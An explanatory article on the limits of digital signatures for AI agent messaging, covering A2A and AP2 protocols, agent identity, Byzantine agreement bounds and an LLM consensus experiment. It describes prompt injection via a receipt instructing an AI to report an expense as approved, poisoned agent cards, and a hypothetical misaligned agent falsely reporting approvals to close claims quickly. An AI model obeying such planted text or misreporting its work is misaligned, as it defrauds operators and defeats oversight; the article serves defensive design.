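# Why authenticated messages between AI agents can still be dishonest

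## What a signature on an agent's message proves

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It reads files and mail, calls other software, spends money, and hands parts of a job to other agents. Agents that work together act on each other's messages, so the receiving agent needs to know that a message comes from the party whose name is on it. Banks and software distributors have had the same problem for decades. The standard tool is the digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anybody can check. A signature reliably shows that a particular key was used to sign a message, but what the message says can still be false.

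Suppose agent A processes a company's expense claims and agent B pays them. B receives a message in A's name, with a signature attached, that reads "the manager approved this $100 expense". The manager never approved it. Whether the signature helps B depends on how the false message came about.

### How signing and checking work

A's operator first runs a key-generation algorithm, which picks a private key at random and computes the public key that goes with it. A keeps the private key, and everybody may have the public one. To sign, A's software reduces the message to a short digest (a hash, which comes out differently if even one character changes) and combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature. B feeds the message, the signature and A's public key into a verification algorithm, which returns "accept" or "reject". With sk for the private key, pk for the public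 key, S for signing and V for verification, a working scheme satisfies

V(pk, m, S(sk, m)) = accept, for every message m.

The scheme must also resist forgery. The accepted definition of this goes back to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest in 1988. It assumes that attackers know the public key and can ask the signer to sign as many messages of their choice as they like. They succeed if they then produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of succeeding. Persuading the signer to sign a particular sentence doesn't count as forgery, because the definition allows attackers to request signatures. A signature scheme can therefore fully meet this definition even if an outsider talks agent A into signing a message that says the manager approved the expense.

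When the check succeeds, B learns which identity sent the message (authentication) and that nobody has changed it since (integrity). In *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a US federal standard, Chen, Moody and colleagues add that the recipient can show the signature to somebody else as evidence of who produced it (non-repudiation). If B hands the signed message to an auditor a year later, A's operator will have a hard time claiming that someone else wrote it.

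All of this depends on conditions outside the algorithm. A's private key has to stay private. B has to get A's public key from a source it trusts, because anyone can generate a key pair and put A's name on it, and B has to check that A's operator has not revoked the key. A signature also stays valid after its first use, so a recorded request for $100 will verify again if it is resent, which is why payment systems number their transactions. The claim that signatures can't be forged is itself a mathematical assumption, and on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards.

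### Five questions about one message

People call a message or an agent "verified" or "trusted", and either word can cover five different questions:

1. Who sent this?
2. Has anybody altered it?
3. Was the sender allowed to say this, or to ask for it?
4. Does the sender mean to mislead?
5. Is it true?

The signature check settles the first two. For the third, B needs a record of what each identity may do, such as an entry allowing A to report approvals of up to $500. No computation on keys can settle the fourth or the fifth, and settling one of those does not settle the other. An honest agent, meaning one that follows the agreed procedure and does not try to mislead, can still be wrong, and a dishonest agent can tell the truth when it suits its aims.

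At least four different things could have put the false expense message in front of B.

An outsider may have forged a message that appears to come from agent A. Without A's private key, the outsider can't produce a valid signature, so the message fails verification and agent B discards it. B also discards a genuine message from A if someone intercepts it and changes a $10 expense to $100, because the signature no longer matches. Cryptographers designed signatures to detect this kind of forgery and tampering, and B needs no other check to catch them.

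A may be compromised, meaning an outsider steers it while it keeps its valid credentials. The employee who wants the money could attach a receipt with small print instructing any AI system that reads it to report the claim as approved. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection. A reads the receipt, follows the instruction and signs the message. Verification correctly succeeds because A did send the message.

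Even without an attacker, A may be misaligned, meaning that its own goals or dispositions lead it to act against its operator or its peers. Suppose A's training rewarded it for closing claims quickly. A looks for an approval and finds none, but it reports one anyway because that closes the claim, and the signature on its report is also valid.

Finally, A may be mistaken. The manager may have approved a different $100 expense that week, and A matched the approval to the wrong claim. A followed its procedure and nobody tried to deceive anyone, but B still pays the claim because the signature is valid.

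| Cause of the false message | Signature check | May A report approvals? | Who means to mislead B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider forges it | fails | does not arise | the outsider |
| A is compromised | passes | yes | the outsider |
| A is misaligned | passes | yes | A |
| A is mistaken | passes | yes | nobody |

In the last three rows, B receives the same sentence with a valid signature from the same key, so it can't tell the cases apart. The difference matters to whoever has to repair the system. If A was compromised, a new key won't help while A keeps reading the same receipts. If A is misaligned, it needs to be retrained or replaced, and its operator should also suspect every other copy of the same model. If A was mistaken, it may only need better records.

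The first row needs a qualification because a signature identifies only a key. An outsider who has stolen A's private key can sign messages that pass the check, so attributing a message to A depends on how well the operator has guarded that key.

### What agent protocols sign in late 2026

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that gives agents from different vendors a common format for communicating. It passed 150 participating organisations in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Each A2A agent that takes on work for others publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher may sign this card. The publisher signs everything except the signature field, using a standard form of the card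 so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature, and names the key. Signing is optional, and the specification recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

The messages that the agents then exchange have no signature field. A message has eight fields: an identifier, references to a conversation and a task, the sender's role, the content, metadata, extensions, and references to other tasks. The role field distinguishes only client from server. Artifacts, which carry an agent's finished work, have no signature field either. A2A relies on ordinary web security instead. Production systems must encrypt the connection, clients should check the server's certificate, and the server must authenticate every request using the credentials sent with it, such as an access token. The server's own policy then determines what an authenticated client may do.

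If A sends the expense message over A2A, B can tell on receipt that the request came with A's credentials. B cannot prove this to an auditor later from the message alone, because nothing in the message depends on a key that only A holds. If a third agent relays A's words, they reach B under the third agent's credentials. The core standard does not define message signatures, but two companies could agree on an extension that adds them.

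Sources differ on what a signature achieves, even for the cards. The Linux Foundation presents signed cards as cryptographic identity verification. Ghumare (2026) is more careful in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for agent developers: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." The client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In "shadowing", an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. In "context poisoning", the descriptions inside a card contain instructions aimed at the language model that will read it. A signature defeats shadowing if the client already knows the genuine provider's key. A client that fetches the key from an address in the card itself learns only that the card's author controls that address. Poisoning is harder to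 prevent, because a provider can validly sign its own malicious card.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, assumes that where a language model handles the communication, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". It therefore requires signatures from parties other than the agent. The merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the goods and the price. The user signs two "mandates", one for what to buy and one for how to pay. A user who is present sees the finished checkout and signs on a trusted screen run by ordinary code, without any language model.

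A user who won't be present for a purchase signs an "open" mandate in advance. It contains the agent's public key and the user's constraints. Kaushik, of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, mentions a budget and the permitted means of payment. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one specific purchase. The merchant and the payment provider receive the mandates that concern them, and ordinary code checks that the closed mandate satisfies the constraints in the open one. The merchant and the payment provider then issue signed receipts, which can be used with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

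Under this design, B would not rely on A's sentence about the manager but would ask for a mandate signed by the manager, which A could not produce even if it were compromised or misaligned. A can still choose the worse of two purchases that the constraints allow. It also drafts the mandate that the manager signs, by a process that AP2 leaves out of scope. One safeguard depends on the agent's good conduct. To stop an agent from using a single open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the previous one. Since the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, a prudent payment provider would keep its own list of used mandates.

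Other designers want to put much more into the identity itself. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an Agent Identity Card that a central registry issues and signs:

card = Sign_registry(agent identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max)

The sign ‖ means the items are joined, and S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. The card ties the agent to its developer, a digest of its code, the person who deployed it and the setting in which it runs. Suppliers sign a separate credential for every skill and tool. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives some of the first one's permissions and no others. Revoking the first agent's card also revokes the cards of all agents below it. A signed log records what each agent did. So far this is only a design. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance measurements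 to later publications.

B would learn a great deal about A from such a card, but nothing about the expense. Zou and colleagues list six threats: identity spoofing, escalation of permissions, abuse of delegation, organisations that cannot verify each other's agents, fraud over payment and usage, and denial of past actions. The list does not include a false statement from a correctly identified agent acting within its permissions, and the card seems unable to deal with one. The digest of A's code stays the same when A reads a poisoned receipt, because the attack changes A's input, not its code. A protected component keeps the private key from thieves and from A's application logic, but that logic can still request signatures. Anyone who can steer A can therefore get a sentence signed, which is the request that the 1988 definition permits. The log might help afterwards if it shows an investigator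 that A never opened the manager's mail before reporting the approval.

### Why agents need identities all the same

Suppose that in the expense example A has no identity of its own, and the manager has shared their login with it to save time. A enters the approval itself under the manager's name, and the company's records show that the manager approved $100. Nobody can distinguish this from a real approval, and the manager may have to answer for it.

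In *Back to the Future*, an article that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe such sharing of logins as a common pattern. They argue that every agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. The case is strong because many other controls depend on separate identities. A company must be able to tell A apart from other users before it can let A report approvals but not make them. An audit log is useful only if it separates what the manager did from what the manager's agent did. Separate identities also let the company revoke A's access without locking the manager out. And deciding whether to blame A's developer, its operator or the person who gave it too much access has to start from a record of which agent acted.

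Many agents do not yet meet even this standard. Developers often give them API keys or bearer tokens, which are long strings that a program presents to gain access. These "do not prove identity", as NIST puts it, because anyone who obtains the string can use it, and such strings are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. When agents work this way, B cannot reliably tell who sent a message, let alone answer the harder questions. The existing remedies are credentials that expire quickly and cover only one narrow purpose, and protocols that require the sender to prove with each request that it holds a private key.

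Asking a human to confirm every step is a poor substitute. NIST compares it to the flood of login prompts that attackers send to wear people down until they approve one without looking. A manager who must click "allow" forty times a day will eventually approve a $100 payment that should have been refused, and that approval will still be genuine.

Identity and tight permissions also have limits, as their advocates acknowledge. According to NIST, even a strictly limited agent may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding forgotten credentials. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, summarises official guidance in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit logs. The logs in that scenario are accurate, because authorised agents did approve the payments.

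When an accountant compares A's reports with the manager's own records and finds approvals that the manager never gave, A's separate identity lets the company lower A's limit, revoke its key, and review every payment that A's messages triggered. If A had been using the manager's login, the accountant would have to doubt everything the manager ever approved.

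## The Byzantine generals problem, with and without signatures

In the expense example, the accountant discovers the false approvals after the money has gone, but the agents that receive A's messages have to act sooner. If there are several of them, A can also tell them different things, which computer scientists call equivocation. A can tell B, which pays claims, that the manager approved the $100, and tell C, which keeps the accounts, that the manager refused it. Both messages come with A's valid credentials, and B pays a claim that C has entered as rejected. If B then checks with C, B learns only that C reports receiving a different message from A, and can't tell whether A or C is lying.

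*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how large a group must be for its honest members to cope with others who send conflicting information. The motivation was computers built from several processors, where a broken part may do this, but the paper describes the problem using an army. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, such as attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. A loyal general follows the agreed procedure exactly, which a language model in that role may not manage. A traitor may lie, stay silent or conspire with other traitors. Engineers now use "Byzantine fault" to mean a failure in which a participant may behave in any way at all. Below, n is the number of generals and f is the number of traitors.

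### What the generals have to achieve

Lamport and colleagues begin with two requirements. All loyal generals must decide on the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Because the second requirement is "hard to formalize, since it requires saying precisely what a bad plan is", they consider how the generals reach a decision instead. Each general reports an observation to all the others, and everyone combines the reports by the same robust rule, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then swing the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, and in that case, Lamport and colleagues argue, neither decision should be called bad.

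That argument is reasonable for a matter of judgement, such as whether to attack, but much weaker for a question of fact. The manager either approved the expense or didn't, and an even split among the agents doesn't make both answers acceptable.

What remains is the task of getting one general's report to everybody in the same form. Lamport and colleagues state it for a commander who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

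- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

IC stands for interactive consistency. To solve the original problem, each general takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use this value as my report". All loyal generals then hold the same list of n reports and apply the same rule to it.

Neither condition requires the order to be good. If the commander is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and the loyal lieutenants satisfy IC1 as long as they all obey the same order, even one that leads them into an ambush. If the commander is loyal but has misjudged the enemy, IC2 requires every loyal lieutenant to carry out the mistaken order. Likewise, a solution would make B and C act on the same report from A, even when A is honest but has matched the approval to the wrong claim.

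### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

The problem's difficulty depends on what the messengers can guarantee. Lamport and colleagues define "oral messages" by three assumptions: every message arrives as the sender sent it (A1), the receiver knows who sent it (A2), and the receiver can detect that an expected message has not come (A3). A1 gives integrity on each direct link, and A2 is authentication, so the generals already know for certain who is talking to them. The messages are "oral" only in that a sender controls their content completely. A lieutenant who passes on the commander's order can therefore change it, and nobody can check whether he has.

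Agents that use the core A2A standard are in much the same position, because when C relays a message from A, B has only C's word for what A said.

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of them is a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander is the traitor and sent conflicting orders, or Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and misreported the order.

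In one situation, the commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 falsely reports an order to retreat. IC2 then requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. In the other, the commander is the traitor and ordered Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, which Lieutenant 2 loyally reports. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations, so he can't tell which is real. A procedure that makes him attack in the first situation must therefore make him attack in the second as well.

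The treacherous commander has ordered Lieutenant 2 to retreat, but Lieutenant 1 reports that the order was "attack". For all Lieutenant 2 knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so Lieutenant 2 must retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, so IC1 fails.

Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The conclusion here still holds, because they had published a rigorous proof of it in 1980.

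The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let 3f generals withstand f traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating f of the 3f generals. If one of the three were a traitor, at most f of the simulated generals would be traitors, so the procedure would work, and the three could take their own decisions from it. Since three generals cannot withstand one traitor, no such procedure exists. With oral messages, a group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand f traitors.

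Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time ordered if the commander is loyal. If three generals could do this when one of them was a traitor, the commander could use 1:00 as a code for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. This would solve the original problem for three generals, which is impossible.

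A group that can authenticate only the immediate sender of each message needs more than two-thirds of its members to be honest, even if they make random choices or accept a weaker standard for their decision. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) assumes authenticated channels and no signature keys. It proves that, even when participants can toss coins, n > 3f is necessary for every requirement that a group could not meet by always giving the same default answer.

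### Four generals and one traitor

With a fourth general, a simple procedure works. Lamport and colleagues call it OM(1), for oral messages and one traitor:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order came from the commander.
3. Each lieutenant now has three values, one received directly and two by relay, and obeys the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat", and so does the lack of any majority.

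Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and something unpredictable from Lieutenant 3. Lieutenant 1 follows the majority and attacks. Lieutenant 2 does the same, so both conditions hold.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay truthfully. Suppose the commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. After the relays, every lieutenant has two "attack" messages and one "retreat" message, so they all attack. The traitor has failed to divide them but still chose the outcome, since sending "retreat" to two lieutenants would have made all three retreat.

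The procedure handles more traitors by recursion. In OM(2), each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a new run of OM(1) with the remaining lieutenants, so the group also checks what each lieutenant claims to have heard. The number of messages rises quickly. Seven generals can withstand two traitors, but the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

### What signatures change

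The impossibility for three generals depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport the commander's order, which signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues add an assumption, A4, that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can verify the signature. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors may share their keys and sign for one another.

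The signed procedure is SM(m), where m is the largest number of traitors it has to withstand. Each lieutenant keeps a set of the orders seen so far, which starts out empty.

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives an order checks the chain of signatures on it, which must begin with the commander's. The lieutenant throws away anything improperly signed and ignores an order that is already in the set. A new order goes into the set. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed it, the lieutenant adds a signature and sends the order to all lieutenants who have not yet signed.
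3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies a fixed rule to the set. A set with a single order yields that order, and an empty set yields "retreat". For a set with several orders, any rule will do, provided that all lieutenants use the same one.

With signatures, three generals are enough to cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander is a traitor who signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant countersigns the order he received and sends it to the other, so both end up with the set {attack, retreat}. They apply the same rule to that set and therefore take the same action. They also know that the commander is a traitor, because his signature is on two different orders and nobody else could have forged it. With oral messages the lieutenants could only accuse each other, but the signed orders are evidence of the equivocation that they can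 show to anyone.

If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 wants to report that the commander ordered a retreat but has no retreat order signed by the commander, so Lieutenant 1's set contains only "attack".

The proof for larger groups depends on the length of the signature chains. When the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant gets the true order directly, and no other order can carry the commander's signature, so IC2 holds. When the commander is a traitor, it is enough to show that any order accepted by one loyal lieutenant, Ann, also reaches any other loyal lieutenant, Bob. If Bob has already signed the order, he has it. If he hasn't, and fewer than m lieutenants have signed, Ann passes it on to him. If m lieutenants have signed, Ann does not pass it on, but at least one of them is loyal, because the commander is one of the at most m traitors and so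 at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors. That loyal signer sent the order to Bob on first receiving it. Ann and Bob therefore end up with identical sets of orders, and IC1 holds.

This argument does not require a majority of loyal generals. If eight of ten generals are traitors, the two loyal ones still agree. The only lower limit is n ≥ f + 2, because agreement needs at least two loyal generals.

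Signatures also help where some generals can't reach each other directly. The extension of OM to such networks needs many separate paths between generals, and in a group of the minimum size, 3f + 1, every pair must have a direct link. With signatures, the loyal generals only need to be able to reach one another through chains of loyal generals. The procedure then takes more relaying, but a signed order arrives unchanged. If the only route to a loyal general runs through traitors, no procedure works, because the traitors can withhold the messages.

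Signatures do not stop a traitorous commander from signing one bad order and sending it to everybody. Each lieutenant's set then contains a single order with a valid signature, all loyal lieutenants obey it, and both conditions hold. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem in a computer, where a faulty input device may supply meaningless values. Their solutions can only ensure that all processors use the same value. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. In the expense example, signatures would let B and C catch A if it told them different things. If A tells both of them that the manager approved, they have no contradiction to catch and need a second source for what the manager did.

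### Why ordinary signatures are not quite enough

Besides unforgeable signatures, the proof for SM(m) requires that a loyal general's signature appear on only one order within a run of the procedure. Gong, Lincoln and Rushby (1995) pointed out in *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication* that a digital signature does not guarantee this when the same participants run the procedure repeatedly, as they would in practice.

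Suppose A reports on a batch of claims every day. Yesterday it truthfully signed "refused", and today it truthfully signs "approved". A faulty C has kept yesterday's message and forwards it to B today. B now holds two conflicting statements with A's valid signature, so the test that exposes equivocating agents leads B to conclude wrongly that A is a traitor. This can happen without malice. Gong and colleagues describe how a hardware fault could make a processor pick up a message from the wrong buffer while two runs are in progress.

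Lamport and colleagues had already recommended adding sequence numbers to signed values. Gong and colleagues show that each signed message must also identify its run, so that nobody can reuse it in another run going on at the same time, and include evidence that it is fresh. A timestamp provides this evidence if the clocks agree. But a faulty participant might sign messages dated in the future, and an accomplice could store them and release them after the first participant has been repaired. Counters have the same weakness. Giving a repaired participant a new key solves the problem. A nonce, a random number that the receiver supplies and the sender must sign, avoids it but requires an extra round and longer messages. A participant that restarts after a failure can't reset its counters to zero, because old messages would then look new. It has to ask the others for the current state, using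 nonces to prove that their answers are fresh.

Two faulty participants can make a third look guilty if the signed result is the same whatever order people sign in. With some early schemes, a random string might also verify as somebody's signature on some value, so the message needs enough redundancy to make such accidents useless. A scheme that satisfies the 1988 definition of security rules out these accidental signatures.

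Chris Walter, who helped design a fault-tolerant computer for flight control, gave Gong and colleagues a more basic objection to signed protocols: "in life-critical systems we prefer to make as few assumptions as possible". The procedure tolerates a failed processor as one more fault, but if the signature scheme fails, the proof no longer holds for any processor. Gong and colleagues therefore added signatures to a version of the oral procedure, so that the group still has something close to the oral guarantees if the signatures fail.

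Gong and colleagues compared the designs by computer for five processors and two rounds of messages, over many combinations of faulty processors and links, including some worse than the designs could be expected to survive. With sound signatures, their hybrid failed in 12% of the fault configurations and the purely signed procedure in 13%. With broken signatures, those figures rose to 24% and 43%. They say the percentages are useful only for comparing the designs. Still, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported make this kind of fallback look more attractive.

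### Signatures do not shorten the exchange

OM(m) and SM(m) both take m + 1 rounds, one for the commander's message and m for relays. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong proved that no procedure guaranteed to withstand f faults can always finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the participants exchange. In 1983 Dolev and Strong showed that the same bound holds with authentication.

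SM(m) can fail if it stops too early. If there are f traitors, including the commander, and the group stops after f rounds, the traitors can pass a signed order among themselves, adding one signature per round, and reveal it in the last round to a single loyal lieutenant. The lieutenant accepts the order but has no time to tell anyone. One more round prevents this, because an order that arrives in round f + 1 must carry f + 1 signatures, so at least one loyal general has signed it and already sent it to everybody.

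Signatures can reduce the number of messages. The 1983 paper contains a signed procedure that takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages the honest participants send grows only in proportion to n × f.

For a system with a strict deadline, the limit on rounds may matter more than the limit on group size. Gong and colleagues observe that flight controllers and similar machines generally have time for only two rounds. With two rounds, a system can tolerate at most one fault, with or without signatures, and signatures only reduce the number of processors needed from four to three. Agents built on language models may take seconds or minutes to send each reply, so their operators could well face the same constraint.

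### How many agents a group needs even with signatures

The condition n ≥ f + 2 applies only to the task of obeying a single commander. Groups of agents often have a different task, in which each member has its own view, perhaps after checking the manager's records, and the group has to make one decision that reflects those views.

One modest requirement, called strong validity or strong unanimity, is that if all honest agents put in the same answer, the group must decide on that answer. Even this requires n ≥ 2f + 1, as a symmetry argument shows. Suppose n = 2f, half the agents vote "pay", the other half vote "reject", and all of them follow the procedure and sign every message. If the "pay" half is honest and the "reject" half consists of f traitors who follow the procedure but vote falsely, the group must decide to pay. If the "reject" half is honest and the "pay" half are the traitors,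 the group must reject. The messages and signatures are the same in both cases, so the group makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one of them. Better cryptography cannot help, because the traitors forge nothing. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) uses this argument to derive the bound from a more general theorem, and *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) notes that it holds even when the participants have a trusted setup beforehand.

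With 2f + 1 agents and messages that arrive on time, the group can meet the requirement. Each agent takes a turn as commander in SM(f) and sends out its vote, and all honest agents end up with the same list of votes. If the honest agents all voted "pay", their votes form a majority, because at least f + 1 agents are honest and at most f are traitors.

#### When messages can be late

Assumption A3, that a receiver can detect a missing message, requires a known limit on how long a message may take to arrive. Real networks don't always meet such a limit, and neither do agents, which may be busy with something else. A common compromise is to assume partial synchrony, in which messages may be arbitrarily late until some moment that nobody knows in advance, and arrive within a fixed time after that.

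Under these conditions the requirement returns to n ≥ 3f + 1, even with signatures. For example, in a group of three agents, A is faulty and B and C are honest. B favors "pay", C favors "reject", and messages between them are delayed for an hour. A sends a signed "pay" to B and a signed "reject" to C. B can't wait indefinitely for C, because C might be faulty and never answer. B has two signed votes for "pay" out of a possible three, its own and A's. If A and B were the honest pair, the group would have to pay, so B pays. By the same reasoning, C records a rejection. When the delayed messages arrive, B and C can prove that A equivocated, but B has already paid. Signatures expose equivocation only once one agent sees both conflicting messages, and delays can prevent that until after the decision.

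B faces a choice between what computer scientists call safety (nothing bad is decided) and liveness (something is eventually decided). If B waits for C, a silent agent can block the group forever. If B doesn't wait, B and C can reach opposite decisions.

The way out is to require a quorum, a fixed number of matching signed votes, and to make the group large enough for any two quorums to share an honest agent. Since f agents may never answer, a quorum can have at most n − f members. Two groups of n − f agents drawn from the same n overlap in at least

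2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

agents. Up to f of these may be faulty and willing to sign for both sides. The overlap is sure to contain an honest agent only if n − 2f > f, and that means n > 3f. An honest agent signs only one of two conflicting decisions, so two conflicting quorums can't both form. With four agents and one traitor, a quorum has three members and any two quorums share at least two agents, one of them honest. With three agents and one traitor, two quorums of two may have only the traitor in common. Protocol designers still use this count. *Juggernaut*, a 2024 protocol meant to work whether or not the cryptography holds, includes a proof step in which *Juggernaut* (2024) establishes that at least one honest participant helped to form both of two signed certificates.

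Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, prove that the limit applies to every nontrivial requirement. With n ≤ 3f under partial synchrony, a group can meet only requirements for which some fixed answer is always acceptable, because a participant can't distinguish a faulty participant that stays silent from an honest one that is slow. If message delays never become bounded, no procedure without randomness can guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash.

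Constantinescu and colleagues consider groups that don't know whether their network is punctual or unreliable. With signatures, such a group can withstand f₁ faults if messages arrive on time and f₂ if they don't, with f₂ no larger than f₁, only if n > 2f₁ + f₂. Seven agents can thus be set up to survive three traitors when messages arrive on time and none when they don't, or two in either case. The limit of 3f + 1 participants assumes an adversary who decides which messages are late. If the delays are random instead, *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) shows that 2f + 1 participants with signatures reach agreement with high probability. This result is of little help to an operator whose agents communicate through a server that one of the traitors can slow down.

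#### When there are many possible answers

Strong validity protects the group only when all honest agents give the same answer. This limitation matters less when there are only two possible answers, because if the honest agents disagree, each answer has an honest supporter. With three or more, strong validity permits a group whose honest members disagree to settle on an answer that only a traitor proposed. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, examined the stricter requirement that the decision be the input of at least one honest participant, and showed that the number of honest participants needed grows with the number of possible answers.

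The reason extends the argument with two halves. Suppose there are k possible answers and n = kf agents, with f agents proposing each answer. Any answer the group picks was proposed by only f agents, who may all be traitors. The group therefore needs n ≥ kf + 1. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) gives the same condition, n > kf, as a theorem of Matthias Fitzi and Juan Garay, who proved tight bounds for several kinds of network. If messages are signed and arrive on time, this condition is also sufficient, because the agents can share all their answers through SM(f) and pick the most common one. At least f + 1 agents must have proposed that answer, so at least one of them is honest. Without signatures, the older limit of 3f + 1 also applies. *Reaching strong consensus in the presence of mixed failure types* (Siu, Chin and Yang, 1998) puts the number of tolerable faults in that case at (n − 1)/max(k,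 3), rounded down.

The table shows the smallest group that can withstand one, two or three faulty agents. "Unsigned" means receivers know the immediate sender but can't check what a relayed message originally said.

| Task | Messages | Smallest n | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey one commander consistently | unsigned, punctual | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Obey one commander consistently | signed, punctual | f + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
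| Decide yes or no, respecting a unanimous honest vote | signed, punctual | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Decide yes or no, respecting a unanimous honest vote | signed, late for an unknown time | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Pick one of five answers that an honest agent proposed | signed, punctual | 5f + 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Language-model agents usually answer in free text, so the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. The honest agents may all word their answers differently, in which case each answer has one supporter and the traitor's can't be told apart from the rest. Constantinescu and colleagues note that when the range of possible inputs is large compared with the group, no procedure can guarantee a decision that comes from an honest participant.

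Designers then have to settle for a weaker requirement that suits the question. They can let the group return "no decision" whenever it can't agree on an honest input. For a quantity such as a room's temperature or the amount of an expense, they can require a result within the range of the honest agents' values. This doesn't help when the numbers are only labels, since supplier 2 isn't a compromise between suppliers 1 and 3. The simplest option is for the operator to replace the open question with a short list of answers before the agents vote, though this gives whoever draws up the list considerable power over the result.

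A vote between two options can go against the one that most honest agents prefer. Suppose seven agents vote, at most one of them faulty, on a network that can delay messages indefinitely. Six votes have arrived, three for "pay" and three for "reject", and the group has to decide without the seventh, which may never come. If the missing agent is honest and wants to pay, and one of the "reject" votes came from a traitor, the honest agents favour paying by four to two. If the missing agent is honest and wants to reject, and one of the "pay" votes came from a traitor, they favour rejecting by four to two. Either decision may therefore overrule a clear majority of the honest agents. *Quick Order Fairness* reports that Fitzi and Garay proved the general result. On such a network with up to f faulty agents, no procedure can guarantee that the winning option trails the honest agents' favourite by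 fewer than 2f honest votes.

All of these limits depend on f, which an operator has to estimate. The estimate is too low if one party secretly runs several of the agents. An honest agent that is wrong does not count towards f, because it follows the procedure. If four agents built on the same model misread the manager's note in the same way, the group has no traitors and its vote to pay is unanimous.

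## An experiment in which language models try to agree despite a saboteur

A language model in the role of a loyal general is given its procedure as written instructions and may follow them loosely. To find out how much this matters, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of language models to agree on a number, first without saboteurs and then with them, in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026).

The simulation gave the agents perfect authentication. A saboteur could not send messages under another agent's name, send different messages to different agents, or stop anyone's message from arriving. Forgery and equivocation therefore could not explain a group's failure.

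### The rules of the game

Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a short public reason for it and keeps a private note on its strategy. The agents then look at the proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if at least two-thirds of all agents (counting the saboteurs) vote to stop. No number is better than any other, and an agent gains nothing if the group picks its own number.

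Berdoz and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- Valid consensus: the game stops, and all honest agents hold the same number, which one of them started with.
- Invalid consensus: the game stops, but the honest agents hold different numbers or share one that none of them started with.
- No consensus: the 50 rounds run out.

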